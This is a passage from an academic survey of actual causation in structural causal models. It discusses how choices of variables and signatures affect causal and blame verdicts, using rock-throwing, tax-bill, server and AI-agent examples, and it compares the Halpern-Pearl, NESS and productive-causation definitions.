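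Halpern calls treating voters' preferences as exogenous "somewhat draconian", because loyalty comes in degrees and a variable must be either exogenous or endogenous. He prefers to keep the preferences endogenous and rank situations by how normal they are. A Democratic vote would be much less normal for Jack than for Jill, so Jill's abstention is a better cause.

The two election models have different signatures, so someone who is unsure whether to treat Jack's loyalty as fixed cannot include both in one epistemic state under the fixed-signature assumption.

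### Turning an unknown equation into an unknown context

When the candidate models do share a signature, a modeller can combine them into one by adding an exogenous variable that selects the equation. Galhotra and Halpern set out the construction, which follows a sketch by Balke and Pearl from 1994. For the shopping agent, whose customer may reject an order (F = 1) because of a wrong item (E1 = 1) or a wrong payment (E2 = 1), it works as follows:

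1. List the 16 possible functions from E1 and E2 to F (2⁴, because F can be 0 or 1 for each of the four combinations of E1 and E2).
2. Add an exogenous variable U_F whose possible values are these 16 functions.
3. Replace the equation for F with F = U_F(E1, E2), which applies whichever function U_F has as its value.
4. Give each function the probability that its equation had before. OR gets 0.7, AND gets 0.3 and the other 14 get 0.

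A binary variable with k binary parents has 2^(2^k) possible functions. With one parent there are four (always 0, always 1, copy the parent and reverse the parent), and *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023) gives the exogenous variable four values in this case. With three parents there are 256 functions, and with five there are more than four billion.

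In a context where U_F is OR, each causal formula about the original variables has the same truth value in the new model as in the OR model, and the same holds for AND. The actual causes are therefore the same, δ for the wrong item is still 0.38, and its degree of blame is still 0.66. Utilities do not change either, because they depend only on endogenous variables.

This relies on the rule that exogenous variables cannot be causes. Without that rule, U_F would be a candidate cause. One of its 16 values is the function that never rejects an order, so the customer's standards would pass the but-for test for every rejection. It might be reasonable to call a fussy customer's standards a cause, but the original models had no variable for them.

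The construction changes the signature by adding an exogenous variable. Galhotra and Halpern say that the new model has the same "type" as the old one, meaning that the endogenous variables and their original parents are the same. Models of the same type can have any number of extra exogenous variables. Once the modeller has combined all the candidates, only one model is left, so the fixed-signature assumption holds trivially.

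Treating the customer's rule as a variable, U_F, can also change what an agent learns. Halpern and colleagues draw a new context in each period but keep the true model fixed, to separate randomness in the world from the agent's ignorance. Suppose the customer rejects an order with the wrong item but the right payment. AND could not have produced this result, so if the customer's rule never changes, the probability of OR rises to 1, and the customer will certainly reject the next order like it. But if U_F is part of a context that changes with every order, the next such order still has only a 0.7 chance of rejection. To avoid this, the modeller can draw U_F once and keep it for all later orders. The context then has a permanent part and a changing part, which serve the same purpose as the old division between model and context.

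Another difficulty is that the candidate models may disagree about the direction of causation. If X depends on Y in one model and Y depends on X in another, the combined model contains both dependencies, but never in the same context. Alrajeh and colleagues require a single acyclic graph for all contexts, which rules out the combined model. They note that a 2016 definition by Halpern requires only that the graph be acyclic within each context.

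### Decisions that share a hidden influence

Once each endogenous variable has its own selector, the modeller needs a joint probability distribution over the selectors. Many authors assume that the selectors are independent. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of a model, whereas *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) states that structural equations carry no such assumption.

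Galhotra and Halpern give an abstract example in which independence matters, and two fraud-detection models can illustrate it. The first model flags half of all payments. The second sees the flag and decides whether to block the payment. It blocks every flagged payment, and if someone removed all the flags, it would still block half of them. There are then four possible combinations:

| First model | Second model's rule | Result | Result if the flag were reversed | Probability if independent | Probability with a shared influence |
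|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | Block only if flagged | Allowed | Blocked | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| No flag | Always block | Blocked | Blocked | 1/4 | 0 |
| Flag | Block only if flagged | Blocked | Allowed | 1/4 | 0 |
| Flag | Always block | Blocked | Blocked | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The last column covers the case where both models react to something the logs do not record, such as the merchant's reputation. When the reputation is bad, the first model flags the payment and the second would block it with or without a flag. Galhotra and Halpern calculate the probability of the first row, where a payment goes through but a flag would have stopped it. This probability is 1/4 with independent selectors and 1/2 with the shared influence, although each model on its own behaves the same way in both cases.

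The effect on actual causation is larger. With the shared influence, the second model blocked every flagged payment in the logs and allowed every unflagged one. No flag caused a block, because the second model would have blocked the same payments without the flags. But an analyst who assumed independence would conclude that the second model decides by the flag alone, and therefore that each flag was a but-for cause of the block that followed. The analyst could not discover the mistake by collecting more logs of the same kind.

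Galhotra and Halpern defend independence for cases where all of a variable's parents, including the exogenous ones, are observable and screen it off from every other influence. In those cases, assuming independence gives exact probabilities for counterfactuals instead of only a range, and analysts can estimate these probabilities without experiments. Logged decisions with a hidden common influence do not meet this condition.

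A single exogenous variable can instead select the functions for all the affected variables together, as in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026). This variable needs a value for every combination of functions. In the fraud models, there are two possibilities for the flag and four functions for the block, so it needs eight values. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives the same number for a model of this form. A three-variable example in the linear-programming paper already needs 2 × 9 × 64 = 1,152 values.

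Another option is to keep one exogenous variable for each endogenous variable and let the exogenous variables be correlated. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) proves that this restriction loses essentially no generality in models with probabilities. It loses a good deal of generality in models without probabilities, because under this restriction they cannot represent one exogenous factor, such as temperature, that affects several variables. Epistemic states already allow such correlations because they assign probabilities to whole causal settings. The fixed-signature assumption therefore does not require the exogenous variables to be independent.

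### Where the parameters of a trained policy belong

A modeller can write a trained policy as A = π_θ(S), where S is what the system observes, A is its action and θ are the parameters that training produced. The modeller can treat θ as part of the equation for A, as an exogenous variable, or as an endogenous variable with training as its parent.

Suppose developers trained the shopping agent on flawed data (T = 1). As a result, it always picks the first item on the page (θ = 1). Today the first item is the wrong one (S = 1), so the agent picks the wrong item (A = 1). With better data, θ would have been 0 and the agent would have chosen correctly. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives these results:

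| Place of θ | What a different θ amounts to | Causes of A = 1 among the other variables |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the equation | Another model with the same signature | S = 1 |
| Exogenous variable | Another context | S = 1 |
| Endogenous variable with parent T | Another value of an endogenous variable | S = 1, θ = 1 and T = 1 |

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define a parameterised model that suits the first option. Its functions are indexed by θ, and each choice of θ produces an ordinary causal model. They consider this natural for AI agents whose strategies are neural networks. These models all share a signature, so someone who does not know what an agent learned is unsure only about an equation, as the fixed-signature assumption requires. But the models have no variable for the parameters or the training, so neither can be a cause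 of the wrong choice.

If θ is exogenous, it works like U_F, except that it selects only among functions the network can compute. It still cannot be a cause under the Halpern-Pearl rules. However, [θ ← 0](A = 0) is true with the interventions that Alrajeh and colleagues allow, so we can at least state in the model that other parameters would have led to another choice. Under Gallow's convention, θ = 1 could be a cause.

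Making θ exogenous also shows why a single policy's decisions are rarely independent. If the agent handles two orders, then A1 = π_θ(S1) and A2 = π_θ(S2), with the same θ in both. A modeller who gives each decision its own independent selector assumes that the agent's choice in one order is no evidence about what it would have done in the other.

The third option allows claims about training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops a general version of it. Each ordinary variable has a "mechanism variable", an endogenous parent that determines how the variable depends on its other parents. For a trained policy, the mechanism variable is the policy's decision rule.

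The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. A mouse that has learned this goes right, and finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Suppose someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. If the change comes after the mouse has finished learning and affects only one trial, it is an intervention on an ordinary variable. The mouse still goes right, and its chance of finding the cheese falls to 0.3. If the change applies to every trial, it is an intervention on a mechanism variable. The mouse learns to go left, and its chance returns to 0.7. The question "What if the cheese had been on the left?" therefore has two answers, and a model without mechanism variables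 can produce only the first answer.

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is.

The distinction matters for recommender systems. An earlier proposal was to train a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would probably build the user model from past click data. If so, a change in how recommendations influence people would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. The original diagram has no mechanism variables, so it does not show whether this happens.

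Mechanism variables conflict with the usual assumption that each equation can change without affecting the others. This assumption is reasonable for a policy that has stopped learning, but it fails during training because a change in the environment also changes the policy.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can describe the mouse with or without mechanism variables. The two descriptions are essentially the same causal model, but Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables. As with Jack and Jill, the result depends on how the modeller classifies the variables.

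Cycles among mechanism variables are also a technical obstacle to using these models for actual causation. Jørgensen and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, allow such cycles because agents may adapt to one another. For example, when two pricing agents train against each other, the parameters of each depend on those of the other. With a cycle, the equations may have several solutions, but the definition of an actual cause assumes that the context determines every value. A modeller can remove the cycle by giving each agent a separate parameter variable for each round of training, but then the signature changes with the number of rounds.

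## The view that the choice of variables must be justified

Anyone who fixes a signature settles some causal questions before assigning a probability to any equation. On this view, the choice of variables and values needs its own defence, which assuming a fixed signature does not provide.

The simplest model of the rock-throwing story has only three variables, ST, BT and BS, and the equation BS = ST ∨ BT. Both children throw and the bottle shatters. ST and BT enter the equation in the same way, so the model does not distinguish one child's throw from the other's. Under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, each throw is a cause. Under the modified definition, the two throws are a joint cause, like the soldiers' simultaneous shots.

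Halpern blames the model for omitting that Suzy's rock reached the bottle first. Adding the variables SH and BH supplies this fact, and only Suzy's throw is then a cause. Yet the bottle depends on the throws in the same way in both models. Substituting SH = ST and BH = BT ∧ ¬SH into BS = SH ∨ BH gives BS = ST ∨ (BT ∧ ¬ST), which is equivalent to ST ∨ BT.

If Billy's rock had got there first, the equations would be BH = BT and SH = ST ∧ ¬BH, and the same substitution would again give ST ∨ BT. With five variables, "Suzy first" and "Billy first" are therefore rival models, and an onlooker who did not see which rock hit can give each a probability. With three variables they are the same model, so the epistemic state cannot represent the onlooker's doubt about which rock hit, although that doubt is what matters for deciding who broke the bottle.

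Extra variables need not stand for separate physical events. In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, a bulb lights if switch S is at 0 and battery A is connected, or if S is at 1 and battery B is connected. Both batteries are connected and S is at 1, so battery A seems irrelevant. Under the 2005 definition, A is nevertheless a cause of the light. Under the modified definition, it is part of a cause, because moving the switch and disconnecting A would put the light out, but neither change alone would.

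Halpern adds one variable for each route by which the light can come on, and battery A no longer counts as a cause. In a second device, which satisfies the same equation but works differently, A does seem to matter. Halpern adds different variables for that device, and A remains a cause. He calls the added variables "structuring" variables and admits that the circuit may contain nothing that corresponds to them. But a modeller who adds a variable must be able to make sense of intervening on it. For example, blocking A's route while A is connected and the switch points to it could represent a faulty connection.

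### Conservative extensions and alternating verdicts

Halpern uses the notion of a conservative extension to separate adding detail from changing the story. He calls M′ a conservative extension of M if it has the same exogenous variables, keeps all of M's endogenous variables, and gives each of them the same value as M does in every context and under every setting of the others. He proves that every causal formula about the original variables then has the same truth value in both models.

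Adding SH and BH to the three-variable model is conservative. Then giving Billy's throw a second route to the bottle would not be conservative, because the bottle survives in the five-variable model when SH and BH are both 0, but would shatter in the extended model.

A conservative extension can still change which events count as actual causes. An actual cause must have a witness, and the witness can include the new variables. Suzy's throw passes the modified test only because the larger model contains BH, which can be held at 0.

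Halpern shows that such changes need never stop. His construction starts from a model M₀ with two unrelated variables, A and B, both equal to 1. As an illustration, let A = 1 mean that Bodyguard put an antidote in Victim's coffee, and B = 1 that Victim survived. Nobody poisoned the coffee, so A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1. The next models are:

- M₁ adds X₁, which the context sets to 1. B is now 0 if A and X₁ are both 0. For example, X₁ = 1 could mean that a certain assassin held back.
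- M₂ adds Y₁, with the equation Y₁ = X₁. B is now 0 if A, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, or if A = 1 and X₁ differs from Y₁.
- M₃ adds X₂, which works like X₁. M₄ adds Y₂, which works like Y₁, and so on.

Each model is a conservative extension of the one before, because a new variable makes no difference until someone intervenes on it.

In M₁, the 2005 definition allows X₁ to be set to 0. Victim's survival then depends on the antidote, so A = 1 is a cause. In M₂, A = 1 is no longer a cause because it does not satisfy the definition's extra clause, which requires B to stay at 1 when A returns to 1 and any of the other altered variables return to their actual values. If X₁ returns to 1 while Y₁ remains at 0, the two differ and B becomes 0. In M₃, A = 1 is a cause again, by way of X₂, and in M₄ it is not.

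The theorem concerns the 2005 definition. Under the modified definition, A = 1 never becomes a cause by itself, because the X variables can be held only at their actual value of 1. But over the same sequence, A = 1 still alternates between being part of a cause and not being part of one. In M₁, A = 1 and X₁ = 1 are a joint cause. In M₂, X₁ = 1 is a cause by itself, as shown by setting X₁ to 0 while holding Y₁ at 1, so AC3 excludes the pair.

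Halpern calls the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but does not think it is a problem in practice. A child may first believe that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle and later learn that the rock has to hit it, and the child's causal judgments should then change. But few further discoveries of this kind are likely, since most features that people have overlooked matter only in very unusual circumstances.

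### What normality adds

To make this precise, Halpern ranks worlds by how normal they are and counts a witness only if it describes a world at least as normal as the actual one. A conservative extension must now also leave the old comparisons with the actual world unchanged. He then assumes that a world is never normal enough if one of the *new* variables has a value other than the one its equation gives it in that context. The witness in M₁ sets X₁ to 0 when the context makes it 1, so it doesn't count, and the antidote never becomes a cause.

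Under these assumptions, Halpern proves that a single event that is not a cause in one model is not a cause in any conservative extension. A conjunction of events can still change from a non-cause to a cause, but it cannot go from cause to non-cause and back to cause. In his example, two scanners read a vote. At first, one scanner's reading is by itself a cause of the candidate's win, so the minimality condition excludes the pair of readings. Adding a variable stops that reading from being a cause by itself, and the pair becomes a cause. Adding a second variable stops the pair from being a cause as well.

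For someone who must reason with a fixed signature, "not a cause" is a safer finding than "cause", because adding detail to the model can change "cause" to "not a cause" but not the reverse.

This approach requires departures from a new variable's equation to be abnormal, an assumption that Halpern himself calls strong. Normality ranks worlds without regard to the context. Under the 2005 definition, Suzy's throw is a cause because of what happens in a world where neither child throws. The actual context rules that world out, but the world is not abnormal. The assumption amounts to saying that what actually happened was normal as far as the new variable is concerned. Halpern finds this plausible for the assassins if each variable gets a third value, "not present", which is the usual state of affairs.

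The assumption has a more serious drawback under the modified definition. There, the witness for Suzy's throw holds BH at 0, which breaks BH's equation, so the assumption rules out this witness if SH and BH are the new variables. The two throws then become a joint cause again, as in the three-variable model. This keeps the verdicts stable but loses the distinction that BH was added to draw.

### Gallow's demand for invariance

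Gallow wants the theory of causation itself to provide stability. His principle of Model Invariance requires that if two correct models both contain C and E, they agree on whether C's value caused E's value. Without it, a theory has to say how to combine the verdicts of different correct models. If one favourable model is enough to establish causation, denying it requires checking every correct model. If all correct models must agree, one unfavourable model is enough to deny causation, but establishing it requires checking them all. Under a theory that satisfies Model Invariance, a single correct model containing C and E is enough to establish or deny causation.

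Models may differ greatly and still be correct, so Gallow states two principles about which variables a modeller can safely remove:

- **Exogenous Reduction.** An exogenous variable can be replaced by its actual value if every remaining equation can still produce all the values of its variable. A match lights if someone strikes it and oxygen is present. When oxygen is present, the modeller can drop it and write that the match lights if struck. When it is absent, the equation would become "the match never lights", which wrongly makes striking irrelevant.
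- **Endogenous Reduction.** An endogenous variable can go if it has one parent and at most one child, its parent does not also affect that child directly, and the remaining equations pass the same test. Between a light switch and the light there is a heated filament, but a correct model need not mention it.

Gallow's example of a tax bill shows how these principles create a problem for the Halpern-Pearl approach. The bill needs one more vote. Donors have won over both Sammy (C = 1) and Tammy (A = 1), but Tammy does not want to anger her constituents, so she votes for the bill only if the donors have not won over Sammy. Let D be Sammy's vote, B Tammy's vote and E the bill's passing. The equations are D = C, B = A ∧ ¬C and E = B ∨ D. The modified definition correctly counts winning over Sammy as a cause of the bill's passing, because the bill fails if C is set to 0 while B stays at its actual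 value of 0.

A is inessential, so it can be removed. Tammy's equation becomes B = ¬C, and C = 1 is still a cause. But B is now inessential too, because its only parent is C and its only child is E. Removing B leaves D = C and E = ¬C ∨ D. If C is set to 0, the bill passes whether D follows its equation or is held at 1. No witness is left, so C = 1 is no longer a cause.

Gallow lists the accounts that fail his test: those of Hitchcock, Halpern and Pearl, James Woodward and Brad Weslake, and Halpern's later definitions. In the 2018 draft, he writes that no existing theory in this framework passes. In *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021), he contrasts his theory only with "most of its predecessors".

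Gallow's own theory does not rely on B. It defines dependence within a single equation, where a variable depends on a parent if changing that parent would change the variable while the other parents keep their actual values. In this sense the bill depends on Sammy's vote, and Sammy's vote depends on the donors, with or without B in the model. Chains of such dependence are not always causal, so Gallow adds restrictions that use a list of which values are defaults. He needs the list because very different stories can share the same equations. In one such story, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and lives. With suitably chosen variables, this story has the same equations as the tax bill, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

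Gallow rejects some smaller models as incorrect. Removing both vote variables from the tax-bill model would leave E = A ∨ C, which has the form of the three-variable rock-throwing model. He rejects the resulting model because it represents A and C as acting on E by separate paths, when C also interferes with A's path. Halpern treats the three-variable rock-throwing model as too coarse for the question, but by Gallow's standard it is wrong, even though all its counterfactuals about the throws and the bottle are true.

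### Which values a variable can take

The principles apply only to correct models, and Gallow acknowledges in *A Theory of Structural Determination* that it is still unclear what makes a model correct. The usual answer is that the counterfactuals the model implies must be true. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that this cannot be settled without first saying which possibilities are open.

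McDonald starts from three rules that modellers usually take for granted. The values of one variable must exclude one another, they must cover all the alternatives, and different variables must stand for distinct things. Whether a model obeys these rules depends on which background facts the modeller holds fixed. Suppose a switch sends current to one of two lamps through a single wire. If there can be only one wire, "lamp 1 on" and "lamp 2 on" exclude each other and should be two values of one variable. If someone could add a second wire, both lamps could be on at once, and each lamp needs its own variable.

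Whether the counterfactuals are true also depends on background facts. Alice, a pigeon, pecks only at scarlet things. She lives beside a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. A model has one variable for whether the chip is red and another for whether Alice pecks, and its equation says that she pecks if the chip is red. The equation is accurate given what the factory makes, but it is inaccurate if the chip could have been any colour, because Alice would have ignored a crimson one.

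The choice of variables matters because many philosophers hold that one event caused another if it counts as a cause in at least one suitable model. This standard can give odd results when the background facts are unusual. Suppose the Prince of Wales promises to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. The greenhouse is open only between 12:00 and 12:20, when the biscuits are served on the far side of the palace, so he cannot do both. A variable with the two values "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" is then accurate, and eating biscuits counts as a cause of the plant's death.

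McDonald's solution is to make actual causation relative to a space of possibilities. Eating the biscuits caused the death given the palace timetable, but not given that the Prince could have carried a biscuit to the greenhouse. People choose which possibilities to consider, but they don't choose what caused what relative to those possibilities.

A signature lists the values each variable can take, but not the background facts that make the list complete. Two people can therefore agree on a signature and still disagree about Alice, and they cannot express that disagreement if the signature is fixed. They cannot express it through different equations, because if chips of every colour are possible, no function from "red" or "not red" to pecking is correct. The variable's range has to include scarlet as a separate value.

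### Definitions that need different variables

Definitions of actual causation vary in how much they depend on the modeller's choices. One family develops a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Wright that a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions, or NESS for short. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, combines this with a counterfactual test, in four steps:

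1. A set of values is sufficient for Y = y if Y's equation then gives y whatever values the other endogenous variables take.
2. X = x *directly NESS-causes* Y = y if X = x is sufficient together with some other actual values, and those other values are not sufficient without it.
3. X = x *NESS-causes* Y = y along a path if each value on the path directly NESS-causes the next.
4. X = x is a *cause* of Y = y if it NESS-causes Y = y along some path p, and for some alternative x′, setting X to x′ would not make X = x′ a NESS-cause of Y = y along any subpath of p.

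Suzy's throw passes the test through the path that includes SH. If she had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, but through BH, which is not on that path. Billy's throw fails because BH = 0 contributes nothing to the shattering. Wright's approach is closer to Halpern's than this may suggest, since one of the twelve formalisations of a necessary element of a sufficient set in Beckers's *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) is equivalent to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

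Definitions that follow paths have difficulty with switches. Suppose a switch S sends current through circuit C1 when S = 1 and through circuit C2 when S = 0, and a light comes on if either circuit is live. The light is on with the switch in either position, so most people deny that the switch's position caused it to be on. But S = 1 works through C1 and S = 0 would have worked through C2, so counterfactual NESS counts S = 1 as a cause. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition does too, by holding C2 at 0.

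Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, propose a definition that rejects the switch and keeps Suzy. X = x causes Y = y if some alternative x′ meets three conditions:

1. **Dependence.** Y changes if X is set to x′ and some group W of other variables is set to chosen values, and no smaller selection from X and W can change Y. W can include only variables that would keep their actual values if X alone changed.
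2. **Production.** There is a path from X to Y, avoiding W, on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause of Y = y.
3. **Asymmetry.** If X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

In Suzy's case, W contains BT (Billy's throw), which does not depend on her throw. If neither child throws, the bottle survives, and the path from Suzy's throw to the shattering runs through SH (her rock hitting the bottle). In the switch case, both circuits change when S changes, so W must be empty. The light then stays on when S changes, so the switch fails the first condition.

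The table gives the status of Suzy's throw in four models, and then that of the switch.

| Model | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Counterfactual NESS | Productive causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST and BS only, with Billy's throw taken for granted | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| ST, BT and BS | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause |
| ST, BT, SH, BH and BS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| The same five, but Billy throws only if Suzy does not | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
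| The switch, with both circuits | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

In the second row, Billy's throw has the same status as Suzy's under all three definitions. The definitions give the two throws different statuses only when the model includes the variables SH and BH.

They differ in the fourth row. Because Billy watches Suzy and holds back, every other variable changes if she does not throw. That leaves no variables to put in W, and the bottle still shatters, so her throw does not count as a productive cause. Lee and Bareinboim accept this result for that model because Suzy's throw acts in it as a switch between two ways of breaking the bottle. To make her throw a cause, the modeller can give BS separate values for "broken by Suzy" and "broken by Billy". The modeller can also mark Billy's holding back as a voluntary act and remove its dependence on Suzy, following a legal doctrine that a voluntary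 act breaks a chain of causation.

The tax bill example shows the same sensitivity. When A is included as an endogenous variable, winning over Sammy is a cause under productive causation. Removing A leaves the equations B = ¬C, D = C and E = B ∨ D, which are those of the switch, and winning over Sammy is no longer a cause. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the verdict reverses only when B is also removed.

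Productive causation stops Halpern's alternation without ranking worlds, because A = 1 is never a cause from M₂ onwards. In M₂, the absence of an antidote would itself have met the first two conditions for causing Victim's survival, so the asymmetry condition fails. Lee and Bareinboim prove that it also fails in every later model. Their result requires, among other conditions, that causes have two values and act directly on the outcome. Whether verdicts are stable under conservative extensions in general is still open.

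### One server, three policies

Lee and Bareinboim also show that a finer range for the outcome can replace extra variables. Alice and Bob each send a file to a server, Alice first. The outcome Y is what the server ends up holding: nothing, Alice's file (A), Bob's file (B) or both (AB). If only one of them sends a file, the server keeps it. If both do, what it keeps depends on its policy.

| Policy | Y when both send | Y without Alice's request | Y without Bob's request | Cause of Y's value |
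|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock (keep the first file) | A | B | A | Alice's request |
| Overwrite (keep the last file) | B | B | A | Bob's request |
| Merge (keep both files) | AB | B | A | Each request |

The but-for test is enough to find every cause in this table. If we replace Y with a variable that records only whether the server holds any file, all three policies have the same equation, "Alice sends or Bob sends", which gives the three-variable rock-throwing model again. Each request is then a cause under productive causation, whatever the policy, and the two requests are a joint cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

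The three policies are rival equations of the kind an epistemic state is meant to cover. Suppose an investigator who has not yet looked at the server gives lock a probability of 0.5, overwrite 0.3 and merge 0.2. With the four-valued outcome, the probability that Alice's request was a cause of what the server holds is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the probability that Bob's was is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With the two-valued outcome, all three policies give the same model, so the investigator has nothing to be uncertain about.

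Finer ranges are not always better. If the outcome included the exact second at which the file arrived, a slow network connection would become a cause of it. Lee and Bareinboim reply that the range should depend on the question being asked. Two values are enough for asking why the server holds a file at all rather than being empty, but asking why it holds Alice's file requires more.

### When nobody chose the variables for the question

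Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that modelling choices are partly subjective. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, but no single set of variables is objectively right. After a road accident, an engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist the nearby pub, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. These answers are all reasonable, but they require different variables.

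They still require the choice of model to be justified. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes, for example, must be able to defend the model behind the claim, and the opposing lawyer must know what counts as a fair objection to it. This requirement works well in court, where either side can propose a new variable and call witnesses about it.

The choice of variables is less open to argument in software records, because programmers usually choose the fields for other purposes, such as billing or debugging. Halpern mentions an analysis of software errors in which the program's specification determined the variables. He notes that adding others might improve the verdicts, but that without a principled way to choose them, it is unclear how to automate the analysis.

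The shopping agent shows what can go wrong. Its log has three fields, for a wrong item (E1), a wrong payment (E2) and a rejected order (F). If either error is enough for a rejection, this is again the three-variable rock-throwing model. But suppose the customer checks the item first and, if it is wrong, sends the order back without looking at the payment. The wrong item then pre-empts the wrong payment, as Suzy's rock pre-empted Billy's. With the probabilities used earlier for this example, the order of checking has a large effect on one measure and none on the other:

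| Model | Responsibility of E1 when either error is enough and both occur | Degree of blame for E1 | δ for E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three logged fields only | 1/2 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Customer checks the item first | 1 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Customer checks the payment first | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

δ does not change because it uses only formulas about the logged fields, and a conservative extension preserves all of those. Degree of blame depends on actual causation, so it is exposed to whatever the log left out. Someone who has to work with an inherited signature is therefore on firmer ground with δ, provided that the three fields have the right equations.

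An analyst can still use Halpern and Hitchcock's kind of argument to find faults in a log, and McDonald's three rules are a useful checklist. A status field with the values "delivered" and "returned" omits lost parcels, and separate fields for a price and the same price with tax do not stand for distinct things. The analyst can also point out that the order of checking is missing, but cannot recover it through this kind of argument. The analyst can extend the model if the customer is still available to ask, or if the developers can rerun the agent with a field for the reason for rejection. If only the old log survives, both orders of checking fit it equally well.

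A further difficulty is that developers training a model often select input fields by how well the fields predict an outcome. The three-field model predicts rejections exactly as well as either of the longer ones, even under interventions on the item and the payment. A developer who selects fields this way therefore has no reason to record the sequence in which customers check their orders.

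## The view that models with different variables should be related explicitly

If a developer's log has three fields and a customer knows the order of checking, their models have different variables. Under the fixed-signature assumption, such models cannot belong to the same epistemic state. Several researchers instead accept both models and state exactly how their variables are related.

### What goes wrong with mixed signatures

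Suppose a self-driving car continues along a road and hits an obstacle. An investigator gives probability 0.6 to model 1, in which the car could only continue or brake, and 0.4 to model 2, in which it could also swerve. Let A be the car's action, and let C = 1 if the car crashes. In both models, the car crashes whether it continues or brakes. In model 2, swerving avoids the crash.

The blameworthiness of continuing depends on how much likelier it made the crash than an alternative would have. For swerving, the investigator needs Pr([A ← swerve](C = 1)), but this formula has no truth value in model 1, where A cannot take the value "swerve". There are at least three ways to proceed, and with equal costs they give very different results:

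| Treatment of swerving | Probability of a crash if the car continues | Lowest probability under an alternative | Blameworthiness of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it, since only one model has it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Add it to model 1 as a useless action | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Use model 2 alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dropping the option of swerving is hard to defend, because the investigator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the car could have swerved and avoided the crash. If swerving would have worked in model 1 with probability q, blameworthiness is 0.4 + 0.6q. The other two treatments correspond to q = 0 and q = 1, but the two models do not determine q.

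The right value depends on why model 1 lacks the option. If model 1 describes a car with broken steering, the investigator can redefine the action as "turn the wheel", which is possible in both models but useless in model 1, so the right value is 0.4. But if the person who built model 1 never considered swerving, the model contains no information about q.

Outcomes and utilities raise a similar problem. Suppose model 2 also has a variable H for whether a cyclist in the next lane gets hurt. The overall probability of H = 1 is then undefined, because model 1 has no such variable. Model 1 has a single world in which the car continues and crashes, with a utility of, say, −10. Model 2 divides this world in two, with utilities of −10 if the cyclist is unhurt and −60 otherwise. Before using both models in one calculation, the investigator has to decide whether the −10 in model 1 is the utility when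 the cyclist is unhurt or an average over both possibilities.

### Merging compatible models

Alrajeh and colleagues consider a policymaker who consults several experts, each with a causal model. The models summarise years of experience, but the data behind them are no longer available, so the policymaker cannot fit a new model to the combined data.

An earlier result suggested that no good general method exists for combining causal diagrams. Bradley, Dietrich and List proved in 2014 that no rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must accept any diagrams as input, always produce an acyclic diagram, avoid copying a single expert, and decide whether to draw each arrow only from the experts' opinions about that arrow. The last condition includes a neutrality requirement, which excludes the rule of drawing an arrow only when every expert does.

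Combining causal diagrams by majority vote can produce a cycle even when no individual diagram contains one. Suppose one expert draws A → B → C, another draws B → C → A, and a third draws C → A → B. Two of the three experts support each of the arrows A → B, B → C and C → A, so the majority diagram is a cycle. These experts all use the same variables, so a shared signature does not remove the problem. An epistemic state avoids it by giving each diagram a probability instead of combining them.

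Alrajeh and colleagues combine two models only if they are compatible. For a variable C that both models contain, M1 has at least as much information about C as M2 if three conditions hold:

- MI1. The parents of C in M2 are exactly the variables of M2 that have a path to C in M1 with no other variable of M2 along the way.
- MI2. Every path in M1 from an exogenous variable to C passes through one of those parents.
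- MI3. When someone fixes all the other shared variables, C has the same value in both models, whatever the contexts.

The two rock-throwing models meet these conditions. Let M1 be the model with ST, BT, SH, BH and BS, and M2 the model with only ST, BT and BS. In M2 the parents of BS are the two throws. In M1 the throws affect BS only through the hits, which M2 does not contain, so MI1 holds. MI2 holds because the context affects the bottle only through the throws, and MI3 holds because the bottle shatters in both models exactly when at least one child throws.

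Two models are fully compatible if every shared variable has the same range in both and, for each shared variable with an equation in at least one of them, one model has at least as much information about that variable as the other. The merged model M1 ⊕ M2 contains all the variables of both models and takes each shared variable's equation from whichever model has more information about it. In the rock-throwing case, this is the five-variable model. An onlooker who thinks Billy's rock arrived first and one who thinks Suzy's did have incompatible models, because they disagree about what determines SH and BH.

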